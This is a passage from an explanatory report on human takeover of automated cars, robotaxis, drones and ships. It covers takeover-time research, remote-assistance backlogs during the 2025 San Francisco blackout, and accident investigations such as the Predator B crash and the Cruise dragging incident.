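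In a review of 520 takeover cases, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds between studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

Average response times don't show how long the slowest drivers take. The distribution has a long tail because response times can't fall below zero but can be very long. In a simulator study of 60 people aged 20 to 76, it took seven to eight seconds for 90% of heavily distracted drivers to switch off the automation.

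Even a prompt response may not be competent. Liang and colleagues report that drivers get their hands to the wheel in about the same time whatever the situation, which suggests a reflex. Understanding the traffic takes longer and depends more on the circumstances. They also cite research in which drivers given seven seconds to take over did so with low situation awareness.

Extra time affects the speed and quality of a takeover differently. The table gives the shortest and longest time budgets from six experiments in the review. Car researchers usually measure the time budget up to the moment when the car would reach the obstacle or other limit at its present speed, so their budgets are longer than the time budget defined here.

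| Speed | Shortest budget | Average takeover time | Longest budget | Average takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5 s | 2.10 s | 7 s | 2.89 s |
| 110 km/h | 4 s | 2.28 s | 8 s | 2.80 s |
| 97 km/h | 4 s | 1.75 s | 7 s | 1.79 s |
| 72 km/h | 4.5 s | 2.07 s | 7.5 s | 1.91 s |
| 64 km/h | 5 s | 2.05 s | 10 s | 2.60 s |
| 60 km/h | 3 s | 2.07 s | 15 s | 3.08 s |

In five of the six experiments, drivers took longer to act when they had more time, but they used only a little of the extra time before their first action. At 60 km/h, drivers given 12 seconds more than the shortest time budget waited about one second longer, which left them almost 12 seconds to brake or steer instead of less than one. Longer budgets generally lead to steadier driving and fewer accidents, up to a point, so a longer takeover time does not necessarily mean worse performance.

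Beyond that point, more time stops helping. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. At sea, the further ahead the automation has to predict the traffic, the more often it will be wrong, so the Norwegian team gave its officers only one to two minutes. A ship that gives its operator ten minutes will have to request help in many encounters that would have resolved themselves.

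Researchers have not agreed on how to measure takeover quality either. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators. One is the shortest time to collision during the takeover, where a longer time counts as safer. But a driver can score well by braking hard, which is unpleasant for the people in the car and could surprise the driver behind. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving (2025)* describes a simulator experiment that used several measures. Drivers took over in nine combinations of traffic and distracting tasks, and the researchers recorded their reaction times and the quality of the takeover, both as the drivers experienced it and by objective measures.

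A maritime experiment also needs to measure the speed of the operator's response separately from its quality, because a quick first command can still turn the ship towards a shoal. The distance at which the ships pass is a better measure, but a turn that clears the ferry would score well on it even if it created a new risk of collision with the fishing boats.

Situation awareness is harder to measure because an operator's control inputs do not show it directly. Gregor (2023) built a simulated centre for a container ship in the Arctic, using virtual-reality displays with different levels of immersion. He asked each participant three sets of questions during a run to track changes in awareness, trust and motion sickness. Such questions can reveal that an operator has missed a vessel before she makes a mistake, but they can also draw her attention to what she should look at, so a run with questions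 differs slightly from a normal watch.

### What distance and delay add

The figures for drivers in cars do not apply directly to a remote driver, who relies on screens and speakers and may have been helping another vehicle elsewhere when the request came.

The network delays both the camera image on its way to the remote driver and her command on its way back to the car. If the two delays add up to half a second, a car going 30 miles per hour travels almost seven metres in that time, on top of the distance it covers while she reacts. The car could then stop on a pedestrian crossing instead of before it.

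Delay also makes steering harder. If the car drifts left, the remote operator steers right but sees no change for half a second. She may then steer further right, and when both corrections take effect, the car swings too far. She can avoid this by making small corrections and waiting for each to take effect, which works at low speed. A varying delay is probably worse than a constant one, because she cannot learn how long to wait.

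The same half-second delay matters much less to the container ship in open water. At twelve knots, the ship moves about three metres in that time and takes much longer than half a second to respond to the rudder. The delay would matter more during docking, when a few metres can determine whether the ship touches the quay. If the link broke for half a minute, the operator in the NTNU experiment with 20 seconds available could not take over in time.

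*Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* proposes that the centre run its own copy of the ship's control software, so that the operator can still see what the ship is probably doing during short interruptions to the link. The copy can predict the ship's manoeuvres only while both versions have the same information. If a fishing boat turns during an interruption, the ship may react while the copy continues as before.

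### The interval between alert and override

Shyshova and colleagues ran initial experiments on highly automated inland vessels in 2024. Christensen and colleagues report that the results suggest takeover is likely to take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. An operator who took that long would fail in the shorter of the two NTNU conditions. Captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues gave a much longer time, roughly three minutes, but they first had to get to the bridge.

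The vision-language model that Christensen and colleagues tested is meant to cover this interval. If the model responds within ten seconds and the operator needs more than 20, the vessel can start a cautious manoeuvre at least ten seconds before the operator does. When compared with the choices people had judged acceptable or best in the same harbour scenes, the model did better than simple rules based only on geometry, such as keeping course or heading for the most open water. In scenes with a fire, it increased the vessel's distance from the danger.

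This is evidence that the model can choose a sensible manoeuvre, but not yet that operators take over better afterwards. A manoeuvre already under way could help an operator by giving her more time. It could also confuse her, because the ship is no longer where she expects and she has to understand the manoeuvre as well as the hazard. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give operators the same emergencies with and without the manoeuvre and compare the outcomes. Christensen and colleagues did an early study of the handover display but did not test supervision of several vessels, where the extra seconds would be most useful.

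### Aids that work and aids that might

The evidence is strongest for giving remote operators more time and decision support. Both improved performance in the NTNU experiment, and the analysis by Cheng and colleagues also found that warning participants beforehand had an effect. Researchers are working on earlier warnings for inland shipping, including alerts in three stages (*Three-Stage Predictive Warning System for Human Takeover in Automated Inland Vessels*, 2024).

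Decision support calls for more caution, because a sensor fault that causes the automation to fail may also affect the advice. The operator could then receive high-confidence advice to steer towards a boat that neither system has detected. An experiment that uses only reliable advice cannot measure how often operators would notice such an error.

Alarm design can shorten response times by fractions of a second. In one car experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, drivers who were watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual request and 1.88 seconds when the request also included vibration. Half a second is useful on a motorway but makes no practical difference to an operator who needs four minutes to understand an encounter. Vibration might still help her if she has stopped looking at the screen.

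Displays that explain the automation's reasoning are mostly still proposals. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* recommends several, including gauges that show how close another ship will pass and when, and a display that shows which collision rule the automation is applying. It also proposes an interface that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts the amount of explanation accordingly. This could prevent overload, but it adds another source of error because the estimate can be wrong.

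Explanations might have helped the Norwegian deck officers, who saw where the ship planned to go but not why. The team suggests running the same encounter with two versions of the chart, one of which also marks the vessels the automation has taken into account. An officer who saw that a ferry was not marked would know at once that the plan was unsafe. The test would be easy to run and would measure whether officers make better decisions, which matters more than whether they like the display.

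*Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* also proposes a display that appears automatically when an alarm sounds and gives the operator only the information she needs to get back into the loop. This is reasonable, since operators take a long time to become aware of the situation. But the designer has to decide in advance what the operator will need, and the automation's selection of information may be based on a wrong assessment of the situation.

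None of these maritime experiments compared operators before and after training, the obvious remedy for fading skills. The Norwegian team acknowledges that its officers were used to simulators but new to such automation, and might have done better with practice. If Bainbridge is right, one course at the start of a career would not be enough, because the skills would fade again. Operators would have to keep practising emergencies in simulators, and researchers could measure how quickly their performance declines between sessions.

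### Alert volunteers and frequent emergencies

Volunteers in a takeover experiment know that something will happen, so they watch the screen more closely than they would on an ordinary night shift. After the first emergency, they expect another. In the NTNU experiment, participants had already handled one event when they had to detect the second without an alert. They therefore probably performed better than would an operator who had seen nothing unusual for three weeks.

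However, the participants had only a short time to learn an unfamiliar system, which put them at a disadvantage compared with professional operators, who would know theirs well. Real danger could also make people more careful than they are in a simulator, or it could make them panic. It is hard to say which reaction would be more common, and operators may differ.

The frequency of emergencies strongly affects how the results should be interpreted. Suppose an officer intervenes in three out of four encounters that require it, and also in one out of four that do not. In an experiment where half of the encounters require an intervention, 75% of her interventions are justified. At sea, perhaps only one alert in 100 requires one. If she behaved the same way there, only about 3% of her interventions would be justified, and the other 97% would replace a safe plan with one of her own.

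A remote operator would probably behave differently after dozens of alerts that required nothing. She would learn to leave the automation alone, which would reduce unnecessary interventions but make her more likely to miss an alert that required her to intervene. An experiment with eight consecutive encounters cannot show how she would balance these two errors.

The experiments used different methods, which makes their results hard to combine. The NTNU team gave people 20 or 60 seconds, the Norwegian bridge experiment allowed one to two minutes, and Konishi and colleagues handed over control immediately. *A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026) treats robust test methods and standard assessment procedures as central to research on remote operators. If several laboratories used the same encounters and the same measures of speed and quality,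 they could pool their trials. Centres could also use these encounters to test their own staff, by inserting a simulated ship into an ordinary shift without telling the operator when its alert will come.

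## Records from robotaxi fleets

Robotaxi companies have the kind of record that shipping lacks, because their remote staff answer requests from real cars all day. The companies publish little of it, and most of what is known comes from public failures after which officials demanded answers. Many of these involve Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States. Its remote staff, whom it calls agents, provide remote assistance, so its record covers late and unanswered requests for advice, not failed takeovers.

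### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. The outage also disrupted cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which put Waymo's local fleet at about 1,000 cars.

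A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go, and it may wait at the junction for the answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

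Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 pm the company began recalling some of them because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm the requests rose far above their usual level. The sun sets shortly before five in San Francisco at that time of year, so nightfall may have made the junctions harder to judge, although Waymo does not mention it. At about 5:55 pm the company suspended service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

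The Voice of San Francisco quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's Department of Emergency Management, as saying that problems with the driverless cars began "almost immediately" as the city went dark. She describes a faster start than the other account does, but the two are compatible if the outage spread during the afternoon. Waymo says it took almost an hour to suspend service after the requests surged, though it had seen the first dark signals about five hours before the surge.

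Waymo's cars were still on the streets after it suspended the service. At 5:46 pm Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, and he kept sending messages for the next three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). A car returning to the depot still has to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out, and it may send a confirmation request at each one.

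Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The figure counts stops, nearly two per car, though some accounts misreported it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says not all of the stops happened at dark signals, since ordinary congestion can also hold a car for two minutes. The count can also understate the disruption, because an hour-long stop counts the same as a two-minute one.

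Waymo at first refused to release these numbers. Its representative told the commission in early January that they were trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company published them three weeks later.

### What the city told the hearing

On 2 March 2026, a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo and the city's emergency services. Carroll said her dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July, a California law has required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) noted.

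Carroll also testified that police officers had helped clear Waymo cars from at least four junctions. Futurism reports that the officers called the company or a tow truck, and sometimes moved the cars themselves. Waymo told KQED that it knew of only two cars that first responders had moved by hand, and of 62 that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved. These numbers do not necessarily conflict, because an officer can spend time waiting for a tow truck without moving the car.

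The most serious claim, from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, is that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency vehicles. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. A 40-minute delay can be fatal, but the agency does not report what happened to the patient or how much of the delay was due to the car rather than the surrounding gridlock.

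Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, said that firefighters could not always reach Waymo by phone, and that when they did get through, its remote staff could not always move a stuck car. Waymo's head of incident response programmes, Sam Cooper, took full responsibility for the communication gaps. The company blamed the slow hotline on the same surge that had delayed answers to its cars. The phone line should have been a second way to get human help, but it failed together with the first, much as the operator and the fallback state could fail together in the EMSA fault tree.

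### Waymo's changes

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce how often its cars request confirmation. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they make fewer requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. Waymo has promised better emergency procedures, closer coordination with the city and more training for first responders, and says it has already trained over 25,000 of them. At the hearing, its representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers. They also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into the cars' software, which both the fire and emergency departments had asked for.

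Fewer requests mean fewer blocked junctions but also fewer human checks. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often agents refused requests, a figure Waymo has not published. If they approved every crossing, the check only added delay. But if, hypothetically, cars had sent 3,000 requests during the blackout and agents had refused 1% of them, removing the check would have allowed 30 crossings that an agent would have refused, with only the cars' own software to prevent a collision.

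The outage affected cellular networks, so a lost connection could also have left cars without answers. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and does not mention the networks. The company says a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, so a complete loss of connection should not have left a row of cars waiting at a junction. A weak connection that slowed the answers would be harder to distinguish from a backlog.

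Marking a region also works only for problems that the company has foreseen and recognised. After an earthquake, cars might request help with rubble, fallen cables and people in the road, and a note that the traffic lights are out would not resolve any of those requests. Philip Koopman, who researches autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout "a shot across the bow" in a Reuters analysis carried by the Cyprus Mail. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to meet further permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address.

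### How a backlog forms

A well-staffed centre can quickly fall behind. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 140 a minute. On an ordinary day, 40 requests arrive each minute, and the agents are busy less than a third of the time. A blackout then raises the rate to 300 a minute for ten minutes, after which it falls back to 40.

backlog after the surge = (300 − 140) × 10 = 1,600 requests

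time to clear it = 1,600 ÷ (140 − 40) = 16 minutes

The backlog shrinks by only 100 a minute because the agents also have to handle new requests. If they answer in order of arrival, any car that sends a request between 1 minute and 45 seconds into the surge and 13 minutes after it ends waits over two minutes, even though demand is back to normal once the surge is over. The last car to send a request during the surge waits more than 11 minutes.

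Small changes in the assumptions have large effects.

| Change to the example | Requests waiting after the surge | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 16 minutes |
| Each request takes 45 seconds | 2,067 | 39 minutes |
| The surge lasts five minutes | 800 | 8 minutes |
| Half as many requests arrive during the surge | 100 | 1 minute |
| Twice as many agents are on duty | 200 | 50 seconds |

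Agents may well need 45 seconds per request if the picture is dark and the junction crowded, and the backlog then takes more than twice as long to clear. Halving the requests helps about as much as doubling the staff and is probably much cheaper, which supports Waymo's choice of remedy. The new alert could also shorten a surge if someone acts on it quickly.

The example's backlog of 1,600 requests needs about 1,600 waiting cars, almost twice as many as Waymo had in the affected area, so it fits an event that hits several cities at once rather than the San Francisco blackout. In San Francisco the size of the fleet limited the queue, although a car that had received one answer could send another request at the next junction. Some requests also go unanswered because the car resolves the situation by itself.

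### Why ordinary days are a poor guide

A manager who plans staffing from past demand can underestimate what an emergency requires, because such plans usually assume that cars run into trouble independently. If each of 3,000 cars asks for help once every 75 minutes on average, the centre receives 40 requests a minute, and chance alone would rarely push this above 60. Staff who can answer 140 a minute therefore seem more than sufficient. But if a blackout makes every car ask once in ten minutes, 300 requests arrive each minute. Years of ordinary records would not show this risk, because they contain no minute in which all the cars had the same problem.

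Average waiting times also hide the problem. Suppose agents answer a million requests in a week after an average of five seconds. If another 1,500 cars each wait ten minutes during a blackout, the weekly average rises only to about 5.9 seconds, and the company could still truthfully say that its agents respond within seconds on average.

Additional centres protect a company if it loses one, but not if a surge exceeds their combined capacity. A company can also limit the number of cars. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer cars available if necessary. This works best before a surge, because cars already carrying passengers still have to finish their trips.

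A storm could create the same kind of queue at a remote operations centre for ships. In 11 minutes, the longest wait for a car in the example, a ship travelling at twelve knots would cover more than two nautical miles.

### Staffing and delays

In February and March 2026, seven companies, including the truck company Aurora (2026), replied to questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. Waymo says in its letter that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars. Half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. A US team of more experienced staff deals with collisions, the police and towing.

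Waymo's agents answer requests one at a time from a shared pool and do not monitor any cars, so the ratio is not comparable with one operator monitoring six ships. Waymo says that cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers.

The published figures set an upper limit on how much help the cars receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars drive over four million miles in that time. Even if the agents never paused, they could spend at most about 11 seconds per mile, enough to answer one 30-second request roughly every three miles. The true rate is probably far lower, since keeping waits short requires some agents to be free when a request arrives.

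The companies were more willing to discuss the delay in transmitting data. The figures below come from their letters and from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | Transmission delay | Remote control of the vehicle's motion |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | None |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | None |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to centre, 80 ms back | None |
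| Nuro | 200 ms one way | None |
| Tesla | Not given | Driving at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Median 150 ms one way in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Can prompt a stopped car to leave a fast lane at 2 mph; never used outside training |
| Zoox | At worst 333 ms | None |

Markey's office considers the longer delay when Waymo's agents work from abroad a safety risk, and at the hearing in San Francisco Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to relying on staff in the Philippines in an emergency. Waymo replied that the agents' location had played no part in the problems during the blackout. This is probably right, because the longer distance adds about a fifth of a second to a message and its reply, whereas each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes. Waymo's answer on the number of agents is less convincing. A manager said that the company adjusts the supply of agents to demand,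 but on 20 December it clearly did not do so fast enough.

Delay matters more for Tesla because its remote staff can drive the car, although at 10 mph a car moves only about 2.2 metres in half a second. Staff may take control only when the car is almost stationary. Driving remotely lets them move a stuck car out of the way, which Waymo's agents usually cannot do if the car does not follow their suggestions.

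### Police and firefighters as the fallback

When neither the car nor the remote staff can clear the road, someone at the scene has to do it. Waymo has roadside crews for this, but police officers and firefighters are often closer. Carroll told the hearing that these first responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, which she considered untenable.

The day before the hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and the ambulance looked for another route. A police officer contacted the company, switched off the automated driving system and drove the car into a parking garage. This took him nearly a minute, and Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The city's ambulance service said there was no significant impact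 on patient care, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). The recovery was quick compared with those during the blackout, but it took an officer away from the scene of a shooting.

TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which first responders had to deal with stuck cars. In Redwood City, south of San Francisco, highway patrol officers had turned the traffic around, but a Waymo car was unable to turn. A company employee asked for officers to drive it away and arrange transport for the passenger. The remote staff had noticed and understood the problem but could not solve it from a distance.

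Journalists found six cases, which is few for a company that provides 400,000 rides a week. There may be more, because police have little reason to record moving a taxi as a separate event. The burden also comes at bad moments, because road closures, crashes and blackouts bring both stuck cars and emergency crews to the same street.

Waymo says that first responders asked for a way to switch off the system and move the cars, and that it does not want this to become the default. Giving them this ability is sensible, because an ambulance would otherwise have to wait for a tow truck. But it may weaken Waymo's incentive to respond faster, because a rescue by the police costs the company less than sending a crew. When Cooper said that Waymo had helped train a thousand San Francisco responders, Mahmood objected that the company was only teaching them to do its roadside work better.

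### Cars that could not move

Most of the cars in San Francisco still worked and were only waiting for a response, but in Wuhan, China, the cars themselves stopped working. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, halted in the middle of roads and could not move. Police blamed a "system failure", and an officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

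During the Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan, one passenger spent nearly two hours in a car on a ring road while lorries sped past on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that his calls from the car's screen cut off automatically and that he finally got through on an ordinary service number. Officials reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. China then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

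"System failure" could mean a fault in the cars' software, the network or a central computer. It is also unclear from the term whether remote staff lost contact with the cars or could see them but do nothing. In either case, more staff would probably not have got the cars moving, but they could have answered the passengers, who needed to know whether to stay in the car or get out.

San Francisco had another large jam over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars caught in traffic after a fireworks display apparently ran out of battery and stopped in the road. Company staff and the fire department needed several hours to clear them. Two other cars caught fire after driving over small fireworks, but no one was injured. Trock relied on news reports and social media videos, so it remains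 uncertain how many batteries died and how much they contributed to the gridlock. If the account is right, an agent could have helped only beforehand, by sending the cars away from the crowd while they still had enough charge. Someone would have to watch the whole fleet to make that decision, because waiting in traffic does not by itself prompt a car to request help.

### Three different outcomes

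The first measure of a remote centre is whether the car stops safely, and a centre can do well by one measure and badly by another. In the blackout, many cars waited at the edge of a junction, but Fortune reported that others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them. On the Wuhan ring road, a stopped car could be hit by any vehicle coming up behind it. All these cars had stopped, as a minimal risk condition usually requires, but the remaining risk depended heavily on where they stopped.

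The second is how soon the car moves again. A car in San Francisco might need only a confirmation, whereas a car with a flat battery needs a tow truck. The 96% figure for cars that drove on by themselves is good evidence that the automation still worked, but it includes cars that waited a long time first.

The third is the harm that a stationary car does to other people. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Even if it is correct, this comparison counts only crashes, so it leaves out harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives late. A fleet could prevent many injuries on ordinary days and still cause some in a disaster. To find out how many, investigators would need to compare blocked emergency calls with similar calls on clear streets. They would also have to account for human drivers,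 who block junctions in a blackout too but can usually hear a siren and pull aside without asking anyone.

### What the companies do not publish

All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars request or receive help. Waymo and May Mobility called such figures confidential business information. Markey is campaigning for federal rules on remote assistance, and his office infers from the refusals that the cars may depend on people more than the companies admit. The refusals do not prove this, since a company with a very low rate might also want to keep it from competitors. Motional gave a partial answer, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This shows that the mix of interactions has changed, but not whether the total has fallen.

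The companies also do not publish how long their cars wait for remote help. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds" but does not report the slowest cases. At the hearing, its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

The largest gap in the records is a comparison of outcomes with and without remote help. Waymo points out that a regulator cannot tell from the count of stops whether remote assistance was necessary, because the car might have driven on anyway. Remote advice can also make things worse, as in the case of a car that illegally passed a school bus, which federal investigators are examining. Comparing answered requests with unanswered ones would be misleading, because the cars resolve the easy ones before an agent responds.

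The blackout allows a fairer comparison because cars that reached a dark signal early in the evening presumably got an answer within seconds, while others that sent the same request waited for minutes. Waymo logs every interaction between its agents and cars, so it could check how many of the waiting cars eventually crossed without an answer, how many of those crossings were safe, and how often agents who answered in time told a car not to cross.

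## Accident investigations involving a transfer of control

Logs like Waymo's can be used to measure how often remote help makes a difference, but rarely to find out why a particular transfer went wrong. Accident investigators study one event at a time, working out who or what had control at each moment, what the people involved could see, and what their commands did. Four cases involve a remote centre, and in two of them the remote human made matters worse. The cases are a drone crash in Arizona, two involving driverless cars in the United States, and a runaway ore train in Australia.

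### One lever with two functions

On the night of 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone was patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from a ground control station at an army airfield in Sierra Vista, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the flight in its *Brief of Accident* (2007).

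The station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally used the first, and a camera operator used the second. Each had a condition lever, whose function depended on whether the console was controlling the aircraft or the camera. On the console controlling the aircraft, the forward position kept the engine's fuel valve open and the middle position closed it. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and the middle position, where camera operators usually left the lever, locked the iris.

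| Local time | Event | In control |
|---|---|---|
| After 03:00 | The first console's screen goes blank, then returns with frozen data | The first console, with no current data for the pilot |
| 03:32:57 | The pilot switches control to the second console | The second console |
| 03:32:58 | The data log records the lever in the stop position | The second console |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears | The second console |
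| 03:35:03 | The station loses all data and video | The aircraft's automation |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits the ground | The automation, without an engine |

Before the switch, the pilot told the camera operator, a Border Patrol agent, that he needed the second console, and the agent left the station. The checklist required the pilot to match every control on the new console to the old one, with a pilot in each seat in case they had to switch back. He checked the ignition and the stability system but, because he was in a hurry, did not check the lever, which was in the middle position. That position had locked the camera's iris, but when the second console took over, it closed the fuel valve. The engine stopped even though nobody had moved the lever and both the lever and the valve worked as designed.

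The warning appeared four seconds after the switch, but the alarm used the same tone for every fault. A technician heard it and thought the backup satellite link had dropped out. He may have been right, because the aircraft disconnects that equipment to save its battery when the engine stops. If so, he mistook an effect of the engine failure for the whole problem.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The technician remembered him saying that the second console had locked up too. They shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure, climb by itself and follow a planned route until they regained contact. Deliberately handing control to the automation would have been sensible if the consoles had been the only problem. But the aircraft could not climb without engine power, and shutting down the transmitter had cut the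 link the pilot needed to move the fuel lever forward.

Doing so might have saved the aircraft. It normally restarted its engine automatically if the lever was in the running position, but the automatic ignition also needed the satellite equipment that the aircraft was disconnecting. An instructor who arrived soon after the shutdown saw that the console's controls were in the wrong position. By then the aircraft was too low for a direct radio link with either the main station or a mobile one. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, according to the NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007*, but injured nobody.

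The pilot probably did not need to hurry. The autopilot had been holding the aircraft's height, speed and heading, so a frozen screen did not mean that the aircraft was out of control. Spending a minute on the checklist would likely have done no harm. If takeover time had been measured from when the screen first froze, the pilot would have scored better by skipping the checklist.

The pilot was also poorly prepared. He had 519 hours on an earlier Predator, whose consoles had no such lever to match, but only 27 on this model. His training records contained nothing about switching between consoles. CBP had approved him to fly only with an instructor in the station, but the instructor was in a nearby hangar. The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable cause, with unresolved console freezes, inadequate maintenance and weak oversight as factors. Only two of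 its 22 recommendations concern pilot training, while most of the others cover equipment, maintenance and supervision, including distinct warnings, a backup pilot and a way to restart the engine without the direct link.

The NTSB also wanted a design that would prevent accidental engine shutdowns, but left the method open. The console taking over could keep the current engine setting until the pilot deliberately moves the lever. This might be a better default than blocking the transfer until its levers match those of the first console. If the first console had frozen and could no longer report its lever positions, that check might block an urgent transfer.

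Mismatched controls have also caused an accident on a crewed ship. In June 2022 the trawler *Kirkella* was alongside in Hull, England, when its crew transferred control of the propeller from the bridge to the engine room. The levers that set the angle of the propeller blades, and so the thrust, did not match, according to findings by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) reported in The Maritime Executive (2024). The crew lost control of the propulsion, and the trawler struck a moored tug. The tug partly sank and leaked about 7,000 litres of diesel, according to Marine Link's *Pitch Lever Mismatch Led to Collision* (2024). A remotely operated ship could have controls on board, in its usual centre and in a backup centre, so its operators would have to match settings without seeing each other's levers.

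### A car that moved before anyone could look

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car from the robotaxi company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) filed reports from two investigations of the accident with the California Public Utilities Commission. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, examined what the company knew and what it told regulators. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the car's data. Cruise hired both firms, so neither investigation was official, but both firms had extensive access to the company's records.

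The times below are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in front of the Cruise car, which can now avoid her only by braking at once |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves forward again |
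| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The automation had control throughout. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact either, but would have noticed it and found out what had happened before driving on.

The car moved again because of two errors. Just before the impact, the sensors that tracked objects detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software therefore treated the impact as a side collision, after which the car was designed to pull over to the outermost lane. After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept it from recognising this, so it caused further harm by moving again to reach a minimal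 risk condition.

Cruise's remote assistance staff worked in Arizona. A car sent them a recording within seconds of a collision. According to a Cruise employee's notes from interviews on 10 and 12 October, one operator described the pedestrian landing on the car's hood and added, "You could see and hear the bumps," while another had seen that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel learned of the two operators only after Cruise had cut jobs in December. One declined an interview and the other did not respond, so the investigation could not determine exactly what the remote staff saw that evening, as Fortune (2024) also noted.

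The timings are better established, and they make a successful takeover very unlikely. The car paused for about 0.05 seconds before moving again. Even counting from the impact, a remote operator had only 1.83 seconds to receive the images, understand them and stop the car. Drivers in a car need longer than that on average to take over on request. Stopping the car during the dragging would still have helped, but the dragging lasted only seven seconds. If the second operator's words are accurate, the staff saw the manoeuvre but had no real chance to prevent it.

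According to one document, an engineer preparing for a meeting with federal regulators planned to explain that remote assistance had classified the accident as a minor collision, after which the car was designed to pull over. Exponent attributes the classification to the car's own software, which is far more plausible given how soon the car moved.

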